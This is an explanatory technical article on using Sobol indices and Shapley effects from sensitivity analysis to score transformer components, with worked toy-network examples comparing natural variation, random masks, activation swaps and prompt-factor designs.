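# Sobol indices and Shapley effects as importance scores for neural network components

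## What are component attribution and sensitivity analysis?

Component attribution scores each internal part of a neural network by how much it matters to the network's output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs and where. Global sensitivity analysis is an older discipline from engineering and applied statistics. It studies computer models of physical systems, such as a flooding river or a cooling reactor, and scores each uncertain input by how much of the variation in the model's output it accounts for. The standard scores are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The Shapley effect, a newer related score, divides the output variance among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Interpretability researchers have recently started to apply these formulas to neural networks, but whether the resulting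 scores can be interpreted as they are in engineering depends on details of both fields.

### The parts of a transformer

The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding converts the last vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

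Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a way of looking at this machinery that most later work takes for granted. No layer overwrites the vector it receives. It adds something to it. The running total at each position, which is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, is the residual stream. In the notation of Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, layer $\ell$ performs two updates:

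$$\tilde r_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(r_\ell)), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = \tilde r_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde r_\ell)),$$

where LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector. Researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. The attention block splits further. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual recipe (stack the heads' results, multiply by one large matrix) equals a plain sum of one output vector per head.

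A component is any part that researchers score as a unit: a neuron, an attention head, or the attention or MLP block of a layer. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given prompt. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still often study, has twelve layers and so 24 blocks. A head's output can depend on the outputs of heads in earlier layers, but not on those of other heads in its own layer. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which a first-layer head writes a vector to the residual stream and a second-layer head reads it.

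A score also needs a single number to explain. The common choice is a logit difference,

$$Y(x) = \text{logit(correct answer} \mid x) - \text{logit(wrong answer} \mid x),$$

for instance the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" after the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the model's probabilities nor this difference, which is one reason to like it. Another is that logits are projections of the final residual stream onto the unembedding, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes out for a one-layer model. Apart from the last normalisation, $Y$ is therefore a sum with one term per component. Direct logit attribution simply reads those terms off. It needs no intervention at all, but it counts only what a component writes straight towards the answer and misses whatever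 later components make of the same vector.

### Ablations, swaps and gradients

Measuring those indirect effects requires intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a set of prompts, then runs the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation also typically gives later layers inputs outside the training distribution, unless the network was trained with some of its layers randomly dropped.

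A swap replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt, the donor. It is also called activation patching, interchange intervention or resample ablation, among other names. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one component's activation, such as an MLP's output, with the saved value. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats the swap for the next component. The choice of donor determines what the experiment can find. The Colosseum prompt is in English, concerns a location and names a particular landmark. Ablation disturbs all of this information, whereas a Louvre donor changes only the landmark. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead identify the components that handle language.

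Mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant, such as generic grammar, while zero ablation deletes both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers this an advantage of the first two methods. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once, whereas resampling runs the network with activations from many donors and averages the effects. In a nonlinear network, the two results can differ greatly.

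The direction of a swap matters too. In an AND circuit, the output appears only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Starting from a healthy run, a bad value in either component breaks the output. Starting from a broken run, a good value in A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still bad. In an OR circuit, a good value in either component restores the output of a broken run, but a bad value in only one doesn't break a healthy run. A researcher who swaps components one at a time, in only one direction, will therefore miss A and B in one of the two circuits.

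Sweeps are also expensive, at one run or more per component and prompt. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the cheaper substitutes. Attribution patching takes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation and multiplies it by the difference between the two runs' activations,

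$$\text{score}_k \approx (a_k^{\text{clean}} - a_k^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_k},$$

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The price is a straight-line approximation. COAR, a method that fits a linear model to the results of many ablations, predicts the effect of removing a set of components by summing their individual scores, and so it too leaves relationships between components out.

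These procedures can disagree widely. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which it completes correctly with "Yahoo". They then replaced the first MLP block's activation with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Across their factual-recall prompts, direct logit attribution, zero ablation and a refined form of attribution patching ranked that block 11th, 9th and 13th of 24, while a score based on swaps ranked it first. The rankings measure different things, and much of the trouble is that papers often do not specify which. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that experimenters tend to leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution of prompts.

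### What engineers ask of a model

Sensitivity analysis starts from such choices. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, give the standard set-up as $Y = G(X)$, where $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ is a list of random inputs, $G$ is a deterministic model, often a black box, and $Y$ is a single number. The randomness represents what the engineer does not know, and the inputs need a distribution before anyone can compute a sensitivity.

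*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) distinguishes global sensitivity from local sensitivity, which is the partial derivative of the output at one point. The derivative describes the model only near that point and ignores how much each input varies. For example, if $Y = 2X_1 + 2X_2$ and $X_2$ has ten times the spread of $X_1$, the two derivatives are equal even though $X_2$ produces nearly all the variation in $Y$. Gradient scores for network components are also local, although attribution patching partly accounts for spread by multiplying the gradient by an activation difference.

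The engineers' questions come from decisions they have to make. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists four such questions. Prioritising means finding the input whose uncertainty, if reduced, would lower the output's uncertainty the most, which tells engineers where to spend money on measurements. Fixing means finding inputs that can be set to a constant without losing anything. The other two are which inputs to pin down so that the output variance reaches a target, and which inputs drive the output into a region of interest, such as failure. Engineers also want to know which inputs interact, meaning that their effects depend on each other's values.

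These decisions depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. In an example from *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), three parameters have scaled scores of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02. The score of 0.69 is a reason to collect more data on that parameter first, and the score of 0.02 makes that parameter a candidate for fixing at a constant value or removing from the model. Scores of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.32 would give the same order but justify neither choice. For a neural network, the corresponding decisions are which component to study first and which to prune.

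### The Hoeffding decomposition

Sensitivity analysis answers such questions with one set of numbers by splitting the function $G$ into a constant, single-input effects and interaction terms. This split is called the Hoeffding decomposition, or functional ANOVA. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the idea to a 1923 analysis by Fisher and Mackenzie for factors on a finite grid. Hoeffding extended it to general functions in 1948. Sobol reached it in 1969 by instead building the function up from a basis and collecting the terms that belong to each set of variables.

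Suppose the inputs are independent and $Y$ has finite variance. Write $X_A$ for the inputs in a set $A$, and $E[Y \mid X_A]$ for the average of $Y$ when those inputs are known and the others still vary. The construction begins with the overall mean and at each step keeps only what the smaller sets have not already explained:

$$G_\emptyset = E[Y], \qquad G_i = E[Y \mid X_i] - G_\emptyset, \qquad G_{ij} = E[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - G_i - G_j - G_\emptyset,$$

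and in general

$$G_A = E[Y \mid X_A] - \sum_{B \subsetneq A} G_B .$$

When $A$ contains every input, $E[Y \mid X_A] = Y$, so the $2^d$ terms, including the constant, add up to $Y$ exactly.

The decomposition is useful because its terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. The proof uses the fact that if $j$ belongs to $A$, averaging $G_A$ over $X_j$ with the other inputs fixed gives zero. For a single input, this holds because $G_j$ is a conditional mean minus its own average. For larger sets, it follows by induction. Averaging $E[Y \mid X_A]$ over $X_j$ leaves $E[Y \mid X_{A \setminus j}]$. Among the terms subtracted to form $G_A$, those that contain $j$ average to zero by the induction hypothesis, while those without $j$ are unchanged and sum to $E[Y \mid X_{A \setminus j}]$, so the difference is zero.

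If two sets $A$ and $B$ differ, some input $X_j$ belongs to only one of them, say $A$. When we average $G_A G_B$ over $X_j$ with the other inputs fixed, $G_B$ is constant because it does not depend on $X_j$, and $G_A$ averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) proves this the same way, by integrating over a variable that only one of the sets contains. The argument relies on the inputs being independent, so that $X_j$ has the same distribution whatever values the others have.

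Once the terms are orthogonal, squaring and averaging leaves no cross terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_{A \neq \emptyset} \mathrm{Var}(G_A).$$

The Sobol indices are $S_A = \mathrm{Var}(G_A)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. They are never negative and they sum to one. Most of the analysis uses three quantities built from them.

- The first-order index $S_i = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the share of output variance explained by knowing $X_i$ alone.
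- The closed index $S_A^{\mathrm{clo}} = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_A])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the share explained by knowing a whole set. It equals the sum of $S_B$ over all non-empty $B$ inside $A$.
- The total index $S_{T_i} = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the share that remains, on average, when every input except $X_i$ is known. It equals the sum of $S_A$ over all sets that contain $i$, and also one minus the closed index of all the other inputs.

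Therefore $S_i \le S_{T_i}$, and a gap between them means that $X_i$ interacts with other inputs. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) recommends this interpretation. In practice, analysts rarely compute more than these two indices per input. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) uses first-order indices to answer the engineers' question about which inputs to prioritise, and total indices to answer their question about which inputs to fix.

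A theorem by Sobol′ supports using the total index $S_{T_i}$ to decide which inputs to fix. Fixing $X_i$ at any value causes a mean squared error of at least $S_{T_i}$, as a fraction of the output variance. If the value is drawn at random, this fraction stays below $3S_{T_i}$ with probability at least one half. An input with a total index of 0.01 is therefore fairly safe to fix.

Sobol's numerical example is a product of eight functions, each of one input, where two inputs matter and six hardly do. The two important inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each, and the other six have 0.021 each. These eight indices sum to about 0.78, so interactions account for the remaining 22% of the variance. Half of that comes from the interaction between the two important inputs (0.110).

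### A small example with an interaction

A simpler function shows what can go wrong when we examine inputs one at a time. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2 X_3$, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Iooss and Prieur study this function with correlation between two of the inputs; here we set that correlation to zero.

The terms $X_1$ and $X_2 X_3$ each have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 2$. The conditional mean given $X_1$ is $E[Y \mid X_1] = X_1$, but $E[Y \mid X_2] = X_2 \cdot E[X_3] = 0$, and likewise for $X_3$. Knowing $X_2$ alone does not help predict $Y$, because $X_3$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Knowing both gives $E[Y \mid X_2, X_3] = X_2 X_3$. The decomposition therefore has only two nonzero terms, $G_1 = X_1$ and $G_{23} = X_2 X_3$, and each accounts for half the variance.

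| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 3/2 |

An engineer who ranked inputs by first-order indices would consider $X_2$ irrelevant and fix it at a constant. Fixing it at 0 would remove half the output variance. Fixing it at 2 would change the model to $X_1 + 2X_3$ and raise the variance from 2 to 5. The gradient at the point where all inputs equal their means also misses $X_2$ and $X_3$, because the derivatives with respect to both are zero there. The total indices detect both inputs, but each index includes the half of the variance that the two inputs share, so the total indices add up to more than one.

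The total index has another formula that brings the discussion back to networks. Compute $Y$, draw a fresh independent value for $X_i$ alone, and compute the output again as $Y'$. Then

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{E[(Y - Y')^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

With the other inputs held fixed, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so half their mean squared difference is that distribution's variance. For $X_2$ in the example, the difference is $(X_2 - X_2')X_3$, its mean square is 2, and the formula correctly gives 2/4, or one half. Redrawing one input and keeping the rest closely resembles a swap. Guo and colleagues use this expression with a donor's activation in place of the fresh draw. They put zero ablation on the same scale by dividing its mean squared effect by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$.

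Swap scores and zero-ablation scores are not quite comparable, even though they share a denominator. Setting $X_2$ to zero in the example changes the output by $X_2 X_3$, which has a mean square of 1, so the zero-ablation score is one quarter. Swapping $X_2$ gives twice that score because the replacement value adds its own variance. The same factor of two applies to any independent, mean-zero input in which the output is linear. Interpreting a difference between the two scores therefore requires allowing for this factor first.

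### Why interpretability researchers want these indices

Part of the appeal of a variance index is that it would measure neurons, heads and whole blocks in the same unit, the percentage of the output's variance over a stated set of prompts. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small transformers that predict a property of elliptic curves, used direct logit attribution across 50 models and reported contributions in two measures that cannot be ranked together, ratios of average size and shares of variance. The second layer's MLP had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times that of individual attention heads, while the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the logit variance.

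The stronger reason to use the variance decomposition is that it measures interactions. Zhang and colleagues list missing effects that only a combination produces as a weakness of perturbing one thing at a time. Suppose that, in the AND and OR circuits, independent fair coins decide whether A and B each carry the right signal. In both circuits, the decomposition assigns one third of the variance to A, one third to B and one third to their interaction. Both components therefore receive credit, whereas a one-at-a-time test can miss them depending on whether it starts from a healthy run or a broken one. However, the shares are the same for AND and OR because the interaction terms differ only in sign, which squaring removes.

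Another advantage of Sobol indices is that they add up to the whole variance, so a researcher who has explained 60% of it knows that 40% is still missing. Ablation effects need not add up to a fixed total. In the OR circuit, ablating either component alone in a healthy run scores zero, though removing both destroys the output. However, the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small have 16,777,215 Sobol indices, and neither the 24 first-order indices nor the 24 total indices sum to one when components interact. This is a large part of why researchers are interested in Shapley effects.

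All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. According to *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), using the same formulas on dependent inputs can lead to a wrong interpretation. Component activations in a transformer are dependent, because the model computes those of later components from those of earlier ones.

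## What is the random input when the inputs are network components?

Engineers usually have a distribution for their uncertain inputs, such as a river's flow, which they can estimate from past records. Network components don't come with one. For a fixed prompt, every activation is determined, so no component varies. "The variance due to this attention head" therefore has no meaning until the experimenter makes something vary. There are four main ways to do that.

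- In natural variation, the experimenter samples prompts and only observes the activations.
- With random masks, the experimenter keeps the prompt and switches components on or off at random, independently of one another.
- In activation resampling, the experimenter redraws a component's activation, usually by a swap with a donor prompt.
- In a factor design, the experimenter varies chosen features of the prompt, such as the landmark it names, and leaves the network alone.

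These designs can give the same network very different scores, and a tiny network is enough to see why.

### A network with three components

Let the prompt consist of two independent standard normal numbers, $X$ and $Z$. Component A outputs $X$. Component B reads A's output and copies it. Component C outputs $Z$. The network adds the three:

$$A = X, \qquad B = A, \qquad C = Z, \qquad Y = A + B + C = 2X + Z.$$

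The variance of $Y$ is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. B represents a later block that reads an earlier block's output from the residual stream and writes it again. Everything in this example is linear, so any difference between the scores below comes from the design of the experiment.

### Natural variation

Suppose the experimenter draws many prompts and records the activations. Knowing A means knowing $X$, so $E[Y \mid A] = 2A$, which has variance 4, and the first-order index of A is $4/5 = 0.8$. B equals A on every prompt, so it has the same index. For C, $E[Y \mid C] = C$ has variance 1, so its index is 0.2. The three indices sum to 1.8.

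The total indices are very different. If B and C are known, $Y = 2B + C$ is known too, and no variance remains for A to explain. A's total index is therefore 0, and so is B's. If A and B are known, $Z$ is still uncertain, so C's total index is $1/5 = 0.2$.

All these activations are realistic, since the network produced them, but they are dependent. The sum of 1.8 counts the same information twice, and *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) gives this redundancy as a reason the indices can mislead. The total indices of zero are more misleading. With independent inputs, a total index of zero means the function does not depend on the input at all, as *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) notes. Here A has a total index of zero, yet holding A constant would remove four fifths of the output variance, because B would copy the constant.

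Perfect copying is an extreme case, but the problem appears well before it. Using the formulas that Iooss and Prieur give for linear models with Gaussian inputs, let A and B have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Then

$$S_A = \frac{(1+\rho)^2}{3 + 2\rho}, \qquad S_{T_A} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{3+2\rho}.$$

The first-order and total indices both equal 1/3 when $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 0.5$ they are 0.56 and 0.19, so the total index is only a third of the first-order index.

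Under natural variation, the first-order index measures how well an observer who saw only this activation could predict the output. It does not measure whether the network uses the activation. Suppose the last step computed $Y = 2A + C$ and ignored B. Every recorded number would be the same and B would still score 0.8, so collecting more prompts could not distinguish this network from the original.

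### Random masks

For the second design, fix a single prompt with $x = z = 1$ and toss a fair coin for each component. The coin $m_k$ equals 1 if component $k$ stays on and 0 if the experimenter sets its output to zero. B copies whatever A outputs after the masking, so

$$Y = m_A + m_A m_B + m_C .$$

The easiest way to split the variance is to recode each coin as $s_k = 2m_k - 1$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Any product of distinct $s_k$ has mean zero and square one, and different products are uncorrelated. The variance is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, a standard identity that *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) states for functions of on/off variables. Substituting $m_k = (1 + s_k)/2$ gives

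$$Y = \tfrac{5}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}s_A + \tfrac{1}{4}s_B + \tfrac{1}{2}s_C + \tfrac{1}{4}s_A s_B,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{4}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{15}{16}.$$

A's share is $9/15 = 0.6$, B's is $1/15$, C's is $4/15$, and the interaction between A and B accounts for the remaining $1/15$. The total indices are $10/15$, $2/15$ and $4/15$.

With random masks, the inputs are independent because the experimenter draws each component's mask separately, however strongly the components depend on one another, so the Hoeffding decomposition holds exactly. The total index of A is also no longer zero.

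An interaction between masks may simply mean that one component feeds another. This network only adds, but A and B interact because B copies A's output, so switching B on or off makes no difference when A is off. If the experimenter instead gave B its original input even when A is off, the output would be $m_A + m_B + m_C$, the interaction would vanish, and each component would get a score of 1/3.

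What do the masks cost? First, the variance of 15/16 is not a property of the network. On this prompt the intact network outputs 3 every time, and all the variation comes from the coins. A different coin gives a different answer. If each component stays on with probability $p$, the shares are

$$S_A = \frac{1+p}{2+p}, \qquad S_B = \frac{p^2}{(1+p)(2+p)}, \qquad S_C = \frac{1}{(1+p)(2+p)},$$

and the interaction takes the rest. At $p = 0.9$, A has 0.66, B has 0.15 and C has 0.18, so B has risen from a quarter of C's score to about four fifths of it. B matters more when A is usually there to be copied. The simple $\pm 1$ recoding assumes fair coins, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) stresses. For biased coins one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is the version in *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean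 Functions* (2020).

Researchers have to choose how many components to ablate at once. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of what individual attention heads do, first used masks that zeroed 32 heads at a time, then masks that zeroed only 8, to reduce the side effects of ablating so many. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), which introduced COAR, ablates a fixed fraction of the components each time. When the count is fixed, components are not masked independently, because if one is off, another is less likely to be. The correlation is $-1/(n-1)$ for $n$ components, which is negligible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small (about $-0.007$) but would be $-0.25$ for five components.

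The scores also depend on the prompt. At $x = 2$, $z = 1$, A's share rises to 0.75 and C's falls to 1/12. To get one score per component, the researcher can average the variances over prompts before dividing, which here again gives 0.6, 1/15 and 4/15. Averaging the outputs over prompts before computing the variance would be a mistake in this network, because $X$ and $Z$ average to zero and every mask would appear to have no effect.

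The second drawback is that independent masks can create unrealistic states. Two of the eight masks turn A on and B off, so A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, a combination no prompt can produce. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) had earlier used independent masks to compute Sobol indices for regions of an image, fading pixels towards black or blurring them. A half-blackened photograph is also unrealistic, but its remaining pixels keep their values, whereas ablating a network component can change the outputs of the components after it.

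A mask score therefore measures how much of the spread in the output a component's failures would account for if parts of the network failed at random at this rate. This is close to what someone pruning the network needs to know, but less useful for understanding how the intact network handles ordinary text.

### Activation resampling

Swaps use values that the component really outputs on some prompt. The experimenter draws a donor prompt $(X', Z')$, replaces A's activation $X$ with $X'$, and then has to decide what happens to B.

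If B recomputes, it copies the new value, and the output becomes $Y' = 2X' + Z$. The difference $Y - Y' = 2(X - X')$ has mean square $4 \cdot 2 = 8$, and the redraw formula for the total index gives $8/(2 \cdot 5) = 0.8$. If the experimenter holds B at its old value, the output is $Y' = X' + X + Z$, the difference is $X - X'$, and the score is $2/(2 \cdot 5) = 0.2$. Redrawing B or C gives 0.2 in both versions, since both feed only into the output. A's score is therefore four times that of B or C if B recomputes, and equal to theirs if B is held fixed.

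Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, relate this choice to an old distinction in causal inference. Recomputing corresponds to the total effect of A, through every route, and holding B fixed corresponds to a controlled direct effect, through the direct route alone. A researcher may want either. A swap score is hard to interpret if the report doesn't state which one it used, at least for early components, which have the most downstream components using their output.

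Neither version makes the components independent. The new value of A has no connection with the prompt, but B and C keep whatever relation they had to each other. To recover the classical setting, the experimenter would have to draw A, B and C from three separate prompts. Then $Y$ is a sum of three independent standard normal variables, so its variance is 3 and each component's first-order and total indices are both 1/3. Redrawing A changes the output by a mean square of 2, just as it does in the version that holds B fixed. The score rises from 0.2 to 1/3 only because the variance in the denominator falls from 5 to 3.

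That setting is the target in the theory of Guo and colleagues. Their ideal index assumes that every component keeps its own distribution but is independent of the rest, and they bound the gap between this index and their swap score by

$$\frac{16\, b\, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}} + 3\, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}}{v_0},$$

where $b$ bounds the outputs, $v_0$ is a lower bound on the ideal variance, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ measures how far a swap is from a truly fresh draw, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$ measures how far the activations are from independence. The last term does not shrink with more data. In the toy network (whose outputs have no bound, so the theorem does not strictly cover it) the corresponding gap for A is the one between 0.8 and 1/3. It is also not obvious that 1/3 is the number a researcher should want, given that B really does copy A.

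The choice of donor also affects the scores. Experimenters often pick a donor that resembles the original prompt to keep the activations plausible. Suppose they matched donors exactly on the output, so that $2X' + Z' = 2X + Z$. Given $Y$, the variance of $X$ is only 1/5, so redrawing A with B recomputing changes the output by a mean square of $4 \cdot 2/5 = 1.6$ and gives A a score of 0.16. C also scores 0.16, because any difference in $2X$ between the two prompts must cancel a difference in $Z$. A and C therefore tie, whereas their scores differ fourfold without matching. Guo and colleagues match donors less tightly, on the output and on how much each layer contributes to it. The rankings they cared about stayed stable when they widened the pool and even when they used random donors, but a matched swap still measures something different from an unmatched one.

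Single swaps also cannot reveal every interaction, whichever donor one uses. If A and B both output $x$ on a clean prompt, and swapping A moves both activations together, then $B = A$ after that swap, while swapping B leaves $A = x$. The quantity $(A - x)(B - A)$ is zero in both cases, so single swaps cannot detect a mechanism that adds a multiple of it to the output. Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single swaps miss when each component depends linearly on the others. A cubic polynomial in two activations has 10 coefficients, and single swaps determine 7 combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five activations, single swaps determine 16 of 56, which leaves 71% undetermined. The problem is less severe in trained networks because they are less regular. In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found no cubic interaction that was completely invisible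 to single swaps. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection between the two components was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they swapped both components at once than when they swapped one.

### Factors in the prompt

The fourth design makes the network's inputs random, as engineers do with their models. The inputs $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and $Y = 2X + Z$ gives $X$ an index of 0.8 and $Z$ an index of 0.2. Each input's first-order index equals its total index, the two inputs' indices sum to one, and the network runs only on real prompts. These scores are valid, but they measure the importance of prompt features, not network components.

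The experimenter can study components by combining the factors with swaps. If the donor has the same $Z$ and a different $X$, swapping A, with B recomputed, scores 0.8, and swapping C scores 0. If the donor has the same $X$ and a different $Z$, A scores 0 and C scores 0.2. These scores show that A carries $X$ and C carries $Z$. Guo and colleagues do this with subjects and relations in factual prompts, choosing donors that share one and differ in the other.

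A fully crossed design is difficult with language because some subjects and relations don't make sense together. A prompt can ask where the Colosseum is, but not which instrument it plays. Guo and colleagues restricted their analysis to subjects that appeared in at least three relations in their dataset, which left 47 subjects. If some combinations are missing, the factors become dependent again, but the experimenter can see the gaps and perhaps write more prompts.

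Changing one thing at a time also limits how much a component's swap score depends on its interaction with the rest of the network. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component, so after a swap the component's output comes from one prompt and everything that bypasses it comes from another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual swap score therefore includes an interaction between the two. The size of this interaction is at most the product of the change in the component's output between the prompts, the change in what bypasses it, and the curvature of the rest of the network. The toy network has zero curvature, so it has no such interaction. In real networks, prompts that differ by a single word keep both changes small. In the paper's tests, ranking heads by swaps into the clean run and by swaps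 into the corrupted run gave almost identical orders for such prompts (a rank correlation of 0.996), while for less similar prompts the correlation fell as low as 0.10.

The table collects the values for the toy network.

| Design and score | A | B | C | Are the inputs independent? | Are the activations realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation, first-order | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
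| Natural variation, total | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Fair masks at $x=z=1$, first-order | 0.6 | 1/15 | 4/15 | Yes | No |
| One swap, later components recompute | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | For A and C, not for B |
| One swap, other components held fixed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | For C only |
| A, B and C from separate prompts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | One by one, not together |
| Prompt factors | – | – | – | Yes ($X$: 0.8, $Z$: 0.2) | Yes |

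### Zero, mean and resample ablation as distributions

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation has to replace the output with some value. Each method draws that value from a different distribution. Zero ablation always uses zero, mean ablation always uses the component's average output, and resample ablation samples from the component's own distribution of outputs over prompts.

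The toy network makes the consequences explicit if $X$ has mean $\mu$ instead of zero. The variance of $Y$ is still 5. Replace A with a random value $R$ that is independent of the prompt and has mean $\nu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let B recompute. The output changes by $2(X - R)$, so the redraw formula gives

$$\frac{4\,E[(X-R)^2]}{2 \cdot 5} = 0.4\,\bigl[\,1 + \tau^2 + (\mu - \nu)^2\,\bigr].$$

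The 1 in the brackets is A's own variance, $\tau^2$ is the variance the replacement adds, and the last term is the squared distance between the two averages. Mean ablation has only the first term and scores 0.4. Resampling adds $\tau^2 = 1$ and scores 0.8. Zero ablation scores $0.4(1 + \mu^2)$, which is 2.0 for $\mu = 2$, twice the output variance. Most of that score comes from removing a constant, which is unrelated to how the output varies across prompts.

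Replacing a component's output with its mean can be more disruptive than the alternatives. Suppose a component outputs $+1$ or $-1$ equally often and a later layer squares it, so the result is always 1. Resampling has no effect, as it should, but mean ablation inserts a 0 that the component never outputs, and the square drops to 0. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean. *The Hydra Effect* calls resampling probably the most principled option, because each replacement occurs naturally, but the effect varies a lot between donors, and its experiments averaged over 15 of them.

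Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of a replacement. It can delete information about the prompt, as the experimenter intends, or it can "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that is false or contradicts what other components carry. They propose using the constant that does the least damage on average, and argue that any damage beyond that cannot come from deletion. For squared error in the toy network this constant is the mean, but in GPT-2 small it is not. On prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. If they are right, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations there came from spoofing. They concede that a constant tuned this way may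 also bring in mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task, which would make a component look less important than it is.

How much the choice of replacement matters depends on how much of the network is replaced. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components it identified as important, results for the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the network's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. This larger gap is roughly what one should expect, since the second test replaces nearly all of the components.

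Even for one component, the same rule can be a mild intervention on one prompt and a violent one on the next. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in a single attribute. If a component outputs $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on the other, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, they assign a replacement value $v$ the dose

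$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The original activation has $\lambda = 1$, the partner's has $\lambda = -1$, and values between them are within the natural range. For component A and a pair with $x = 1$ and $x' = -1$, zero ablation has a dose of $\lambda = 0$, halfway between the two activations. For a pair with $x = 3$ and $x' = 2$, the dose is $-5$, far outside the natural range. An average over many prompts mixes these cases in proportions that depend on the data.

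### Independence against realism

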